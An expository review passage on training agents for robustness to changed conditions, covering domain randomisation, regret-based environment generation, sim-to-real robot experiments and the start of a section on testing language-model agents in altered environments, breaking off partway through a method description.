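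In domain randomisation, the designer lists the simulator's uncertain settings, such as friction and mass, and gives each one a range. At the start of each practice run, the computer draws a new value for every setting from its range. The agent acts in that simulated world until the run ends, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the more rewarding actions more likely.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) used this method as the baseline in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, where a 100-kilogram humanoid robot had to walk at a commanded speed. They varied friction and the mass of each body part by up to 40 percent either way, varied motor strength by up to 20 percent, delayed commands by up to 10 milliseconds and pushed the robot at random. Each policy learned from about 983 million control steps, collected from 4,096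 simulated robots practising at once. A single real robot would need 91 days to complete that many steps.

The goal, as *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, is the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E over ξ from ρ [ E over runs of π in ξ [ Σ γ^(t−1) r(s_t, a_t) ] ]

Here ξ is one draw of the settings, ρ is the distribution they come from, and the inner sum is the discounted reward from one run. This is the highest-average rule, with ρ as the designer's forecast. A designer who draws friction evenly from 0.6 to 1.4 times its normal value treats 0.6 as just as likely as 1.0, whether or not there is evidence for that.

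Automatic domain randomisation partly automates the choice of ranges. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes how the ranges grow as the policy improves. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Training starts with a single value for each setting. From time to time, the computer moves one setting to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. If the average score is high enough, the range widens a little, and if the score is too low, the range shrinks. The problem therefore gets harder as the agent improves. The method widens ranges based on the agent's performance rather than the designer's uncertainty, and it can't add a setting that nobody listed.

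Varied training can help a little with conditions it did not include. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) compares versions of a small language model trained to use software tools under either clean or disturbed conditions. The disturbed training included no runtime errors, but it reduced the performance drop from such errors by about 27 percent. The model had become more persistent. Based on the published percentages, the number of failures in which it left out a necessary tool call fell from about 380 to 240, while the number from wrong calls rose from about 430 to 460. The same training made no difference when the model had to choose between tools with the same name.

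### Training on the worst cases

A policy can have a high average score and still fail disastrously in rare environments. If it scores zero on the 1 percent of simulated floors that are icy, its average drops by only about 1 percent, so training does little to fix the problem.

EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues published in 2016, runs the policy in many randomly drawn simulators and trains it only on the lowest-scoring fraction of the runs, such as the worst tenth. Keeping all the runs would make it plain domain randomisation, and shrinking the fraction brings it closer to the worst-case rule. Suppose 80 percent of the survey robot's practice sites are firm ground. The firm-ground specialist averages 8 points and the compromise 6, but over the worst tenth of runs the specialist scores 0 and the compromise still scores 6.

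Another approach is to train a second agent to disturb the first. In a method Pinto and colleagues published in 2017, an adversary learns to apply disruptive forces to a robot, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. The two train in turns, so the adversary keeps finding the robot's current weaknesses. The designer must limit the adversary's strength, because a large enough force would knock over any robot.

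This problem is worse when an adversary designs whole environments. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) note in *No Regrets* that generators rewarded for making the agent fail often produce environments that no agent could solve, like the void in the survey example.

### Generators that seek high regret

Regret avoids this problem because it is zero where success is impossible. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a generator to build environments where the agent's regret is high. True regret depends on the best possible score, which nobody knows, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, on the same environments. The generator's reward is the antagonist's score minus the first agent's. If the antagonist solves a maze 90 percent of the time and the first agent 30 percent, the reward is 0.6. The reward is zero for a maze that both agents always solve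 or one that neither can solve.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a generator should find. In a maze with a locked door and a key, most random layouts leave a way around the door, so the agent can ignore the key. Only a few layouts require the key, so plain randomisation seldom gives the agent practice on them. In theory, if the generator and the agent reach a point where neither can improve against the other, the agent can solve every solvable environment, given certain conditions on the rewards. Actual training may never reach that point, and learned generators tend to produce environments that are too similar to one another.

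A simpler family of methods, described in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), generates environments at random and reuses the useful ones. These methods estimate the agent's regret in each environment and store the highest-scoring ones. They then train the agent on environments from this store and update the scores. One version also makes small random edits to stored environments and tests the results. Mead and colleagues report that methods with a store generally outperform learned generators such as the one in PAIRED.

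These methods do not always beat plain randomisation. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) reports that plain randomisation is competitive in simple environments but falls behind in complex ones. However, Rutherford and colleagues found that even the leading regret-based methods failed to beat it when several simulated robots had to navigate around one another.

They traced the failure to the regret estimates. They took 2,500 environments for a single navigating robot, spread evenly from those a trained agent never solved to those it always solved, and calculated the two most common regret estimates for each. One estimate did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from an environment. The other correlated weakly, but also gave high scores to many environments the agent had already mastered. Both rely on the agent's own prediction of how well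 it will do, which is unreliable when its sensors show only part of the scene.

Rutherford and colleagues replaced regret with a score of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate in an environment. The score is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, about 0.05 when it succeeds 95 percent of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. By default, their method tests the agent on 5,000 random environments, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores and draws half of the training environments from them. They then tested each trained agent on 10,000 new solvable environments and compared results on the ones where it did worst. Their method beat plain randomisation and the regret-based methods in all four settings they tried.

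Training on high-regret environments may therefore be sound, and Rutherford and colleagues found that it worked well where they could calculate regret exactly. Mead and colleagues have since developed a better estimate of regret, along with a generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it. Together these outperformed earlier methods, especially in large mazes. However, both teams' scores are zero for any environment the agent has never solved, so an agent that has never used a key gets no extra practice on mazes that require one.

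### How wide the ranges should be

Cha and colleagues trained their humanoid with three sets of ranges and measured how closely it followed a commanded forward speed:

| Ranges | Friction and mass, relative to normal | Motor strength | Delay | Forward-speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | ±10% | 0–5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Intermediate | 0.6 to 1.4 | ±20% | 0–10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | ±30% | 0–15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

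The error is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large deviations. Cha and colleagues don't name the test behind this comparison, but the intermediate result matches, to four decimal places, their result for a test with a top command of 0.8 metres per second. In that test, they trained the policy in the Isaac Gym simulator and ran it in another, MuJoCo, with every setting at its best estimate. The table therefore probably shows nominal performance in a second simulator, without unusual friction or mass.

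Two simulators calculate contacts and joint movements differently, so a policy closely adjusted to the first can do badly in the second. This would explain how training on the narrow ranges could give worse results even under nominal conditions. Cha and colleagues explain only why the wide ranges gave worse results, which they attribute to cautious behaviour learned in training.

An example shows both effects. Suppose a robot's highest safe speed depends on the grip of the ground and is nominally 1 metre per second. The robot can't sense grip, and falling is penalised so heavily that it learns a speed that is safe across its whole training range. With the narrow, intermediate and wide ranges in the table, it would learn to move at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 metres per second respectively. If the highest safe speed turns out to be 0.7, the narrowly trained robot falls, the intermediate one moves at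 0.6 and the widely trained one at only 0.4. A robot that could infer the grip from its recent movements would not have to slow down as much. The humanoid's policy does have a memory of recent movements, but the wide ranges still made it somewhat less accurate.

The choice of ranges made little difference to sideways movement or turning. The exact figures may not be reliable. In another nominal test with a command of 0.8 metres per second, the policies trained on the intermediate ranges averaged only 0.42, an error of at least 0.38. The results of the two tests of the same training method therefore differ by more than the results for the narrow and intermediate ranges do.

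Other work supports the general pattern. In tests centred on the nominal environment, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* found that narrow randomisation often beat none, but that wider ranges could lose some of the gain. The best width depended on the task and the learning algorithm, so a designer can't simply copy another project's ranges. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, calls this the trade-off between robustness and precision. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* concludes that the caution is useful when the target environment is unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

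### One generalist or several specialists

Training on varied environments can also fail because the agent never learns the task properly. *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a maze in which a corridor leads to five possible goals. The agent receives a number specifying which goal to reach. Every route starts by going right, so the number doesn't matter early in training, and the agent learns to ignore it. It then keeps heading for the middle goal whatever the number is.

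Their remedy is to train one generalist agent on every environment until it stops improving, then copy it many times and train each copy, or specialist, on a few environments where the generalist did badly. The generalist then resumes training, with extra reward for acting as the specialists did. In one set of video games with 1,024 training levels, they assigned the 300 levels where the generalist did worst to 75 specialists, four levels each.

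With the same total practice, this generalist beat one trained in the ordinary way in all seven games tested. On 1,000 levels neither had seen, its scores were 5 to 38 percent higher. How it learned from the specialists mattered. In one game, a generalist that only copied their recorded actions scored 22.1 on new levels, compared with 24.3 for the ordinary generalist and 30.0 for the full method. Specialists often act differently in similar situations, which makes their behaviour hard to copy.

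With a better learning algorithm, the improvement on new levels of that game fell from 23 to about 10 percent, so some of the apparent disadvantage of generality comes from inadequate training. The new levels also had the same rules as the old ones and differed only in layout. In 2023 Wan and colleagues extended the approach to a simulated robot hand that had to grasp thousands of different objects. They alternated repeatedly between generalist and specialist training.

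### Variety inside one machine

The methods so far vary the world around the agent. In *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines*, Hein and Bongard (2026) kept the world the same and varied the machine's parts. They wanted to know whether a machine that has learned to handle differences among its own parts would also cope better with unfamiliar surroundings.

They began by evolving 100 simulated bodies, each with its own shape and movement. Each body had 11 points joined by 21 springs, and a small neural network lengthened and shortened some of the springs to move it to the right across flat ground. Selection favoured bodies that were both fast and unlike the others.

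Hein and Bongard then joined bodies in pairs with connectors, each made of five more springs controlled by another neural network. The connectors had either weak or strong springs and trained on pairs of either identical or different bodies. There were ten connectors of each of these four kinds, and each trained on 100 pairs at a time. Training changed only the connector, so it had to learn to make two bodies travel together when each already had its own way of moving.

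Finally, they placed the pairs in 12 new environments without further learning. These had slopes, steps, gaps, obstacles, ice, sticky ground, sand, wind, a treadmill or low gravity. They tested every kind of connector on pairs with identical bodies and pairs with different bodies, which made eight combinations.

All eight did worse in the new environments than on flat ground. Strong connectors did poorly, while weak connectors that had trained on different bodies and were still joining different bodies did best on average and in most of the individual environments. They also beat single bodies, which travelled almost four body lengths on flat ground but only just over two in the new environments. This combination was also the best on flat ground, so diversity did not reduce nominal performance in this experiment.

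The advantage of training on different bodies does not seem to come only from a portfolio effect, in which a pair of different bodies is more likely to include one that suits the new environment. Hein and Bongard argue that if it did, the best connector would interfere with the bodies as little as possible. They compared each body's movement in the pair with its movement alone and found that connectors altered the weaker body more than the stronger one. Connectors trained on different bodies altered the weaker body even more than the other connectors did, but had about the same effect on the stronger one. They also kept most of their advantage when joining identical bodies, which offer no variety to exploit.

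Hein and Bongard also recorded the internal states of the connectors' networks. In 9 of the 12 environments, connectors trained on different bodies had more states in common with their training than connectors trained on identical bodies did. In wind, they had about 22,000 states that had not occurred in training, against 48,000 for the other group. In effect, a badly matched partner had already pushed and pulled them in ways that resembled wind. The evidence is uneven, though, since on ice the number of states shared with training differed by less than 1 percent between the two groups.

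These results make it unlikely that the gain is purely a portfolio effect, but they don't show how much of it is. The comparison with single bodies uses the average distance those bodies travelled. A better test would compare each pair with whichever of its two bodies travelled further alone. Hein and Bongard think that different bodies also provide a wider range of responses for the connector to use.

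The advantage grew when Hein and Bongard chained 5, 10 or 20 bodies together with connectors that had trained only on pairs. It also grew when the bodies differed in more ways. In some of the new environments, the diverse pairs beat connectors trained for that environment. But Hein and Bongard did not compare their method with domain randomisation across different terrains, so a designer can't tell from this experiment which method makes better use of training time. The simulation also left out energy use, and the designer of a real machine would have to connect many dissimilar parts.

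### Parts with overlapping functions

Biologists use the word degeneracy for different parts whose functions partly overlap. It combines redundancy with diversity: several parts can do each job, but no two have to do the same set of jobs. Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues (2011) tested degeneracy in simulated fleets of military vehicles in *Evolutionary Mechanics*. Each vehicle could do two types of task and divide its time between them. In redundant fleets, any two vehicles did either the same two tasks or entirely different ones. In degenerate fleets, two vehicles could also have just one task in common.

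Suppose there are four tasks, A to D, and four vehicles that each supply 10 hours of work. The redundant fleet has two vehicles that can do A and B, and two that can do C and D. The degenerate fleet has one vehicle for each of the pairs AB, BC, CD and DA.

| Hours needed for A, B, C and D | Redundant fleet's shortfall | Degenerate fleet's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20, 0, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
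| 20, 10, 0, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20, 0, 0, 20 | 0 | 10 |

The redundant fleet can handle any shift between A and B or between C and D. When work moves from C to A, its CD vehicles have spare time but can't do A. In the degenerate fleet, the DA vehicle switches to A while the CD vehicle covers D. The last row shows that overlap doesn't always help, since only three of the degenerate fleet's vehicles can do A or D.

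Whitacre and colleagues evolved both kinds of fleet to handle ten sets of demands. When demand shifted only within fixed pairs of tasks that matched the redundant design, redundant fleets did slightly better than degenerate ones and often reached a perfect score. When the fleets then faced demand that shifted between any tasks, both kinds did worse, but the redundant fleets' scores fell much more. Degenerate fleets also improved faster when the researchers changed the demands and let the designs evolve again. Allowing only a fifth of the fleet to depart from the redundant design produced a considerable gain.

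This benefit depends on vehicles being able to change how they divide their time. When the simulation prevented this, both kinds of fleet did equally badly. Degenerate fleets also needed more rounds of adjustment to settle on a division of work, although most of the improvement came in the early rounds. The vehicles always received accurate information about which tasks needed more work. The comparison also left out the cost of developing and maintaining more types of vehicle.

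### Errors in the simulator

Simulation allows cleaner comparisons than almost any other kind of experiment. Hein and Bongard could give identical bodies to two connectors that differed only in their training, and Rutherford and colleagues could test every agent on thousands of environments. Neither would be practical with real machines. But a simulated experiment shows only what happens in the simulator, which may differ from the real world in ways that changing its settings can't reproduce.

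Cha and colleagues measured the effect of one such error by adding a spring to every joint of the simulated humanoid. Domain randomisation had exposed the three policies to varied friction and mass, but only to rigid joints. When commanded to walk at 0.8 metres per second, the humanoid collapsed under two of these policies and stood still under the third.

Their own method randomises the errors themselves. In each practice run, a neural network with random weights adds forces to the joints that depend on how the robot is moving. The policy trains on many kinds of false physics, including some that no simulator setting can produce. It averaged 0.36 metres per second with the joint springs, less than half the commanded speed, and followed forward commands better than the baseline under nominal conditions. The result still shows that a designer can prepare an agent for some errors without identifying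 them in advance.

Testing in a second simulator, like using a second programming team, catches some mistakes but can miss those caused by a shared assumption. The labels for simulated conditions also need checking. Hein and Bongard set friction to 1.5 for "ice", 1.0 for normal ground and 0.85 for sticky ground, which is the reverse of what the names suggest unless their software defines friction in an unusual way.

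Some errors appear only on hardware. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a riding policy trained without randomisation. In simulation, it was slightly slower than the randomised policy but stayed upright about as often. On the real bicycle, it vibrated violently and fell immediately.

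## Experiments on physical robots: variety, accurate models and adaptation

When a policy works in simulation but fails on a real robot, the designer can train it in more varied simulations, make the simulator more accurate, or let the robot adapt while it operates. Most successful projects have combined these remedies, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. The most useful experiments removed one remedy and measured the difference.

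### Varied training: a robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a policy to control a five-fingered robot hand. They trained it only in simulation, using automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges of the simulator's settings as the policy improves. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the hard part was turning and flipping the cube without dropping it. Each test used the same sequence of 43 turns and flips, which is as difficult as solving a well-scrambled cube.

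| Training | Average turns and flips | Completed half the sequence | Completed all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months of training | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Same policy, without sensors in the cube | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. The best policy also had far more training than the others, so the cube results don't isolate the effect of variety.

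A simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to up to 50 requested positions in a row, gives a fairer comparison. Two policies were trained for the same time and differed only in how the team set the ranges. On the real hand, the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes and the one with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7. In simulation they had scored 40.5 and 42.5 respectively, so the team could not have predicted from those scores that one of them would fail.

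Variety mattered even more for the vision system. When trained on unvaried images, it misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. Training on varied images raised the error in simulation to 6.5 degrees but reduced the error in reality to 7.8 degrees, which avoided a complete failure on the real hand.

Akkaya and colleagues also measured how the real fingers moved and rebuilt the simulated tendons to match. This improved performance significantly, so the project does not show that variety alone is enough. They did not calibrate the cube and relied on randomisation for it instead.

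Their policy was also partly adaptive. It had a memory, and in 10,000 simulated trials its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. When the team wiped the memory partway through, the flips slowed and then sped up again. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then declined, although the policy never did quite as well as when the joint had been broken from the start. These results fit the earlier theoretical result about policies with memory.

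### Correcting the simulator's motors and delays

While teaching Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to trot and gallop, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, found simulator errors that variety did not fix. The simulator's standard motors were unrealistically stable, and its sensors reported every movement instantly. On the real robot, the motors' force levelled off at high currents, and the effect of a command took 15 to 19 milliseconds to register on the computer running the policy. A controller that uses old information to correct the robot's balance can overcorrect and make it oscillate.

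Tan and colleagues compared the standard simulator, the standard simulator with random pushes, and an improved simulator with random pushes. For each, they trained 100 controllers, took the three with the best simulated scores and ran each three times on the robot. All the chosen controllers did well in simulation, but only those from the improved simulator did well on the robot. The improvements were a realistic motor model and a realistic delay, and the controllers failed if either was missing.

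*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* cites this as evidence that varying the dynamics is not enough on its own. The controllers that failed had trained with random pushes rather than varied masses or friction, but Tan and colleagues found that the two techniques had similar effects and treat them as one.

The failure probably happened because every simulated world contained the same error. A policy can recover from thousands of different pushes without ever encountering a delay. Tan and colleagues later varied the delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds, but they knew to include it because they had measured it on the robot. Making a simulation more accurate therefore also helps designers identify what to vary.

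*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) describes a similar failure on a larger machine. The robot fell before completing a single step when its policy had been trained with idealised motors, or with a hand-built motor model that the engineers had spent more than a week tuning. The team succeeded after replacing the motor model with a neural network trained on data from the real motors.

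Randomisation still helped once Minitaur's simulator was accurate. With randomisation, and with only tilt readings as input, all nine runs stayed upright and covered more than 3 metres. However, in simulations that changed one setting at a time, controllers trained with randomisation had scores that were steadier but lower on average than those of controllers trained without it. This comparison probably favours the controllers trained without randomisation, since a real robot may differ from its model in several ways at once.

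Giving the policy fewer inputs also helped on the real robot. Controllers that received the eight motor angles as well scored higher in simulation but lower on the robot. Tan and colleagues think that with more inputs, the real robot is more likely to produce combinations that did not occur in training.

Accurate simulation is harder for soft materials. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes a 2018 project by Matas and colleagues in which a robot arm handled cloth after training on varied images and physics. The arm succeeded about 90 percent of the time on the easiest task but only 40 to 47 percent on diagonal folding and hanging. The survey's comparison of four cloth projects suggests that wider randomisation did least to close the gap between simulation and reality, although the projects differ too much to support a ranking.

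### Inferring load and friction from recent movement

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes rapid motor adaptation, a method that let a 12-kilogram four-legged robot estimate its conditions as it walked. Training has two phases, both in simulation.

In the first phase, training uses 17 quantities that the simulator provides but a real robot would not have: the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. A small network condenses them into eight numbers, which the policy receives as an extra input while it learns to walk. The network and the policy learn together, so the eight numbers come to describe how the robot should change its walk rather than the load or friction themselves.

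In the second phase, another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of commands and movements. This works because a leg on ice or under a heavy load does not move exactly as commanded. The simulator supplies the correct numbers for comparison. Kumar and colleagues train the module on walks in which the policy is already using the module's estimates. These are poor at first, so the training data include many stumbles, and the module learns to recognise conditions even when the robot is walking badly.

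On the real robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second. Neither network changes any further. The module gets its evidence from the robot's walking, so the robot doesn't have to stop and test the ground, unlike the survey robot, which lost 2 points by doing so.

Kumar and colleagues compared several policies in simulations that changed the conditions about once a second and sometimes went slightly beyond the training ranges:

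| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Knows the true conditions | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Fixed policy trained on varied conditions | 62.4% |
| Estimates all 17 quantities directly | 56.5% |
| Rapid motor adaptation with the module switched off | 52.1% |

Knowing the true conditions improved performance by 13.8 percentage points over the fixed compromise policy, and the adaptation module achieved 11.1 points of that gain, or about 80 percent.

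The real robot crossed sand and mud without a failure, and an oily plastic sheet in 90 percent of attempts. It also coped with some conditions outside its training. It had practised with loads of up to 6 kilograms but could usually carry 12, its own weight. It managed a flight of steps on a hiking trail 70 percent of the time, although it had never trained on stairs. Stairs and sinking ground probably disturb the legs much as the simulator's uneven and slippery ground did. The robot had no camera, and a sudden drop or several blocked legs could still make it fall, because half a second of history doesn't help if the first contact topples it.

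To avoid damaging the robot, Kumar and colleagues compared their adaptive policy on hardware only with the manufacturer's controller and with the same policy with its adaptation module switched off. They did not test it there against a compromise, meaning a fixed policy trained on varied conditions. With the module off, their policy lacked information it had learned to rely on, and in simulation it did 10 points worse than the fixed policy. The improvement from switching the module on therefore probably overstates the benefit of adaptation over a well-made compromise.

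The table also shows that estimating the 17 quantities directly worked badly. One reason is that different conditions can look the same. A heavy load and weak motors may both make a leg lag behind its command, and if the remedy in both cases is to push harder, the robot doesn't need to tell them apart.

However, Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025), in *PrivilegedDreamer*, found that directly estimating hidden quantities helped in five simulated tasks. Their agent averaged 669 points, compared with 473 for the method it extended. Each task had only one or two hidden quantities, which makes those quantities easier to identify. In two of the tasks, the goal depended on the hidden quantity. For example, a robot arm had to put heavy objects on the left and light ones on the right, so the agent needed to know each object's weight as well as how hard to push it.

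A weakness of the original method is that the policy trains with perfect information but must rely on estimates when deployed. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) adds a third phase, in which the policy trains again using the module's imperfect estimates. The resulting controller enabled the two-legged robot Cassie to walk over foam, slippery surfaces and rough ground, and to tow a load, without any training on the real robot.

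Other designers have dropped the separate module. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, Radosavovic and colleagues in 2024 trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to choose a humanoid's actions directly from its history of observations and actions. After training in randomised simulations, the network controlled the humanoid Digit as it walked outdoors and handled disturbances, with no change to the network. Kumar and colleagues had earlier tried a single network that took the history as direct input, but their robot walked unnaturally and performed poorly. The later success suggests that the problem was their network or its training, rather than the idea of using a single network.

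### Searching a map of gaits after damage

These controllers respond within seconds, but only to conditions that resemble those in their training. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues prepared a six-legged robot for damage without listing the kinds of damage it might suffer.

Before deployment, a computer simulated millions of ways for the intact robot to walk. It sorted them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, with five levels per leg, and kept the fastest gait it found for each combination. The resulting map held gaits for about 13,000 of the 15,625 (5⁶) possible combinations. Some gaits relied on all six legs equally, while others hardly used one of the legs.

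When the robot notices that it has slowed down, it searches the map in a loop:

1. It picks a gait that the map predicts will be fast, with some preference for gaits unlike those it has already tried.
2. It walks that way for a few seconds and measures its speed with a camera.
3. It corrects the prediction for that gait and adjusts the predictions for similar gaits in the same direction.
4. It stops if the best speed measured so far is more than 90 percent of the best speed that the map still predicts for any gait.

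Suppose the middle left leg breaks. The gait with the highest predicted speed in the map, 0.30 metres per second, now reaches only 0.05. The robot lowers its predictions for all gaits that use the legs in a similar way, so it next tries one that relies mostly on the other five legs, which reaches 0.22. If the best remaining prediction is 0.24, the robot stops searching, because 0.22 is more than 90 percent of 0.24 (0.216).

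Cully and colleagues compared the gaits found in this way with a standard hand-designed gait:

| Condition | Standard gait | Median after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg half its length | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

After damage, the six-legged robot's median search took 8 trials and 66 seconds, and most searches took between 3 and 16 trials. The undamaged robot needed 3 trials and 24 seconds. The six-legged robot had 40 runs in each condition, which makes this one of the larger hardware experiments in the field. A robot arm with eight joints recovered from 14 kinds of damage, usually in less than half a minute.

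The search is fast because the map stores diverse gaits. When Cully and colleagues ran a standard search over a gait's 36 adjustable parameters without the map, it found no gait that worked. With the map, the robot searches only six dimensions, every candidate is a good gait for the intact robot, and one failed test is evidence against similar gaits too. Judging by the growth models, diversity offers almost nothing to a single agent with one attempt, but a single robot with several attempts can benefit because it can try different gaits one after another.

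This requires that a failed attempt does no lasting harm. A walking robot can stumble eight times, but a drone probably can't survive that many failures. The robot also needs a reliable measure of its own success, and at least one stored gait must still work on the damaged body. Discussing a later method of this type, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) points out that this last condition holds mainly for complex machines such as humanoids and robots with many legs. A six-legged robot has more legs than it needs to walk, and the map helps it find a gait that works with the undamaged ones.

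### Continuing to learn under safety limits

In the methods described so far, the networks stop changing once the robot is in use. A robot whose joints wear out over several years may need to keep learning, but learning involves trying actions that might be dangerous. Engineers have known for decades that adaptation can cause failures. In 1967, an adaptive controller contributed to the loss of an X-15 rocket plane.

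In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) let a robot arm continue learning under two restraints. The first is a safety cost, which the arm incurs when it reaches a joint limit, for example. The learning algorithm works only on reducing the average cost when it is well above a set threshold, and only on the task when it is well below. In between, the algorithm combines the two aims and removes the parts of each adjustment that would undo the other.

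The second restraint protects what the policy learned in simulation. Before deployment, the designers estimate each parameter's importance, meaning how strongly the policy's actions depend on it. On the real robot, changing a parameter by an amount *d* incurs a penalty proportional to *F* · *d*², where *F* is that parameter's importance. A parameter that is 100 times as important as another can therefore move only a tenth as far for the same penalty.

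Josifovski and colleagues tested the restraints separately on a task in which the arm had to reach four targets in turn. Without the safety cost, the arm learned to move faster, overshot the targets and hit its joint limits. With the safety cost alone, it adapted quickly to each target but got worse at the others. Only the version with both restraints improved on the original policy over all four targets. But it adapted more slowly, and its task performance improved less because it approached some targets cautiously or stayed away from them.

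In a harder task, the arm had to grasp a box. After 100 practice attempts of up to 20 seconds each, its success rate rose from 20 to 60 percent. These rates are averages over five separately trained policies, and every reported rate is a multiple of 20 percent, so the improvement may amount to three successful grasps out of five instead of one.

The method assumes that real conditions stay within the ranges used in simulation, and it cannot detect when they don't. It tunes a policy to an unknown value within those ranges, and therefore offers no particular protection against unforeseen conditions.

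### New places and engineered ones

Robots can also learn by imitating people, in which case the designer has to choose which demonstrations to collect. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* reports that Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that success in new places grew with the number of different environments and objects in the training data. The growth followed a power law, meaning that each doubling brought a similar proportional improvement. More demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. A designer who has time to collect 1,000 demonstrations should therefore probably record 10 in each of 100 rooms rather than 100 in each of 10. By putting variety first, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for about 90 percent success in new environments.

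The kind of variety matters. In 2025 Xing and colleagues found that when a collection combines several narrow, dissimilar datasets, a policy can learn to recognise which dataset a scene comes from instead of learning the task. Another team improved results by more than 40 percent just by reweighting the parts of a large collection. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* concludes that variety helps most when it matches the ways the target environment will differ, but treats this as a hypothesis in areas with little evidence.

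The alternative to preparing a robot for unfamiliar places is to use it in a familiar one. A factory can standardise its parts, containers and lighting so that the deployment environment matches the nominal one, which reduces the need to hedge. Lin and colleagues measured success in places the robot had not seen, so their success rate is not comparable with one from a production line. A production-line rate is also weak evidence of how the same robot would do in an unfamiliar building. Even in a factory, a robot that handled 95 percent of parts correctly would fail on one in every 20, so the line would need a way to deal with failures.

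### How far the experiments isolate their causes

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* also grades the evidence for one central claim from each of 185 papers. In 145 papers (78.4 percent), the comparison isolated what was transferred, with robots or policies that differed only in the thing under test and had the same data and trials. Only 15 papers (8.1 percent) also reported how much the results varied between trials or training runs. Of the 43 papers on moving from simulation to reality, 34 isolated what was transferred, and 3 of those also reported the variation.

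That variation matters because robot experiments are often small. For example, Kumar and colleagues reported 100 percent success on a foam mattress from about five trials. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48 percent.

An isolated comparison may not tell a designer whether to build an adaptive policy or a compromise. Switching off an adaptation module, for example, shows only how much that policy depends on the module. The grades measure how well a paper controlled its comparison, not how large or realistic the effect was. One person did most of the grading, and the papers were selected by hand, so the percentages do not describe the whole field.

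The survey found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims. It counted a study as a replication only if a team with no author in common repeated the specific comparison under closely similar conditions. Using rapid motor adaptation on Cassie, for example, counts as an extension because both the robot and the training were different. Such extensions are some evidence that a method works, but they don't show whether the original result would hold if the comparison were repeated.

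Results on physical robots can be fragile. Akkaya and colleagues reran a block-turning policy from their own earlier project on the same type of robot hand, after modifying the equipment, and its average fell from 18.8 successes in a row to 4.0.

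## Tests of language-model agents in altered environments

A software agent can fail as easily as a robot hand when its equipment changes. A language-model agent usually writes a command, reads the computer's response and then writes the next command. The user gives it a goal but seldom a method, so the agent relies on what was usual in its training. It may assume that it can write to a certain folder, that a certain program is installed or that a log file contains ordinary text. Neither the user nor the agent has any reason to notice these assumptions as long as they hold.

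Robustness is hard to test in language-model agents. A robot's designer can list friction, mass and delay and vary each one, but an agent at a command line can do the same job with many different programs and files. A tester who alters the agent's environment at random will often change something it never uses or make the task impossible.

### Breaking an assumption on purpose

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, avoided this problem by starting from runs that had succeeded. Their system, AGNI, uses OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 at every stage:

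1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted. The list covers what the agent expects to find, which tools it can use, what it has permission to do and how commands behave.
3. It proposes small changes that would make one of these assumptions false. For each promising change, it builds the altered environment and writes a new reference solution.
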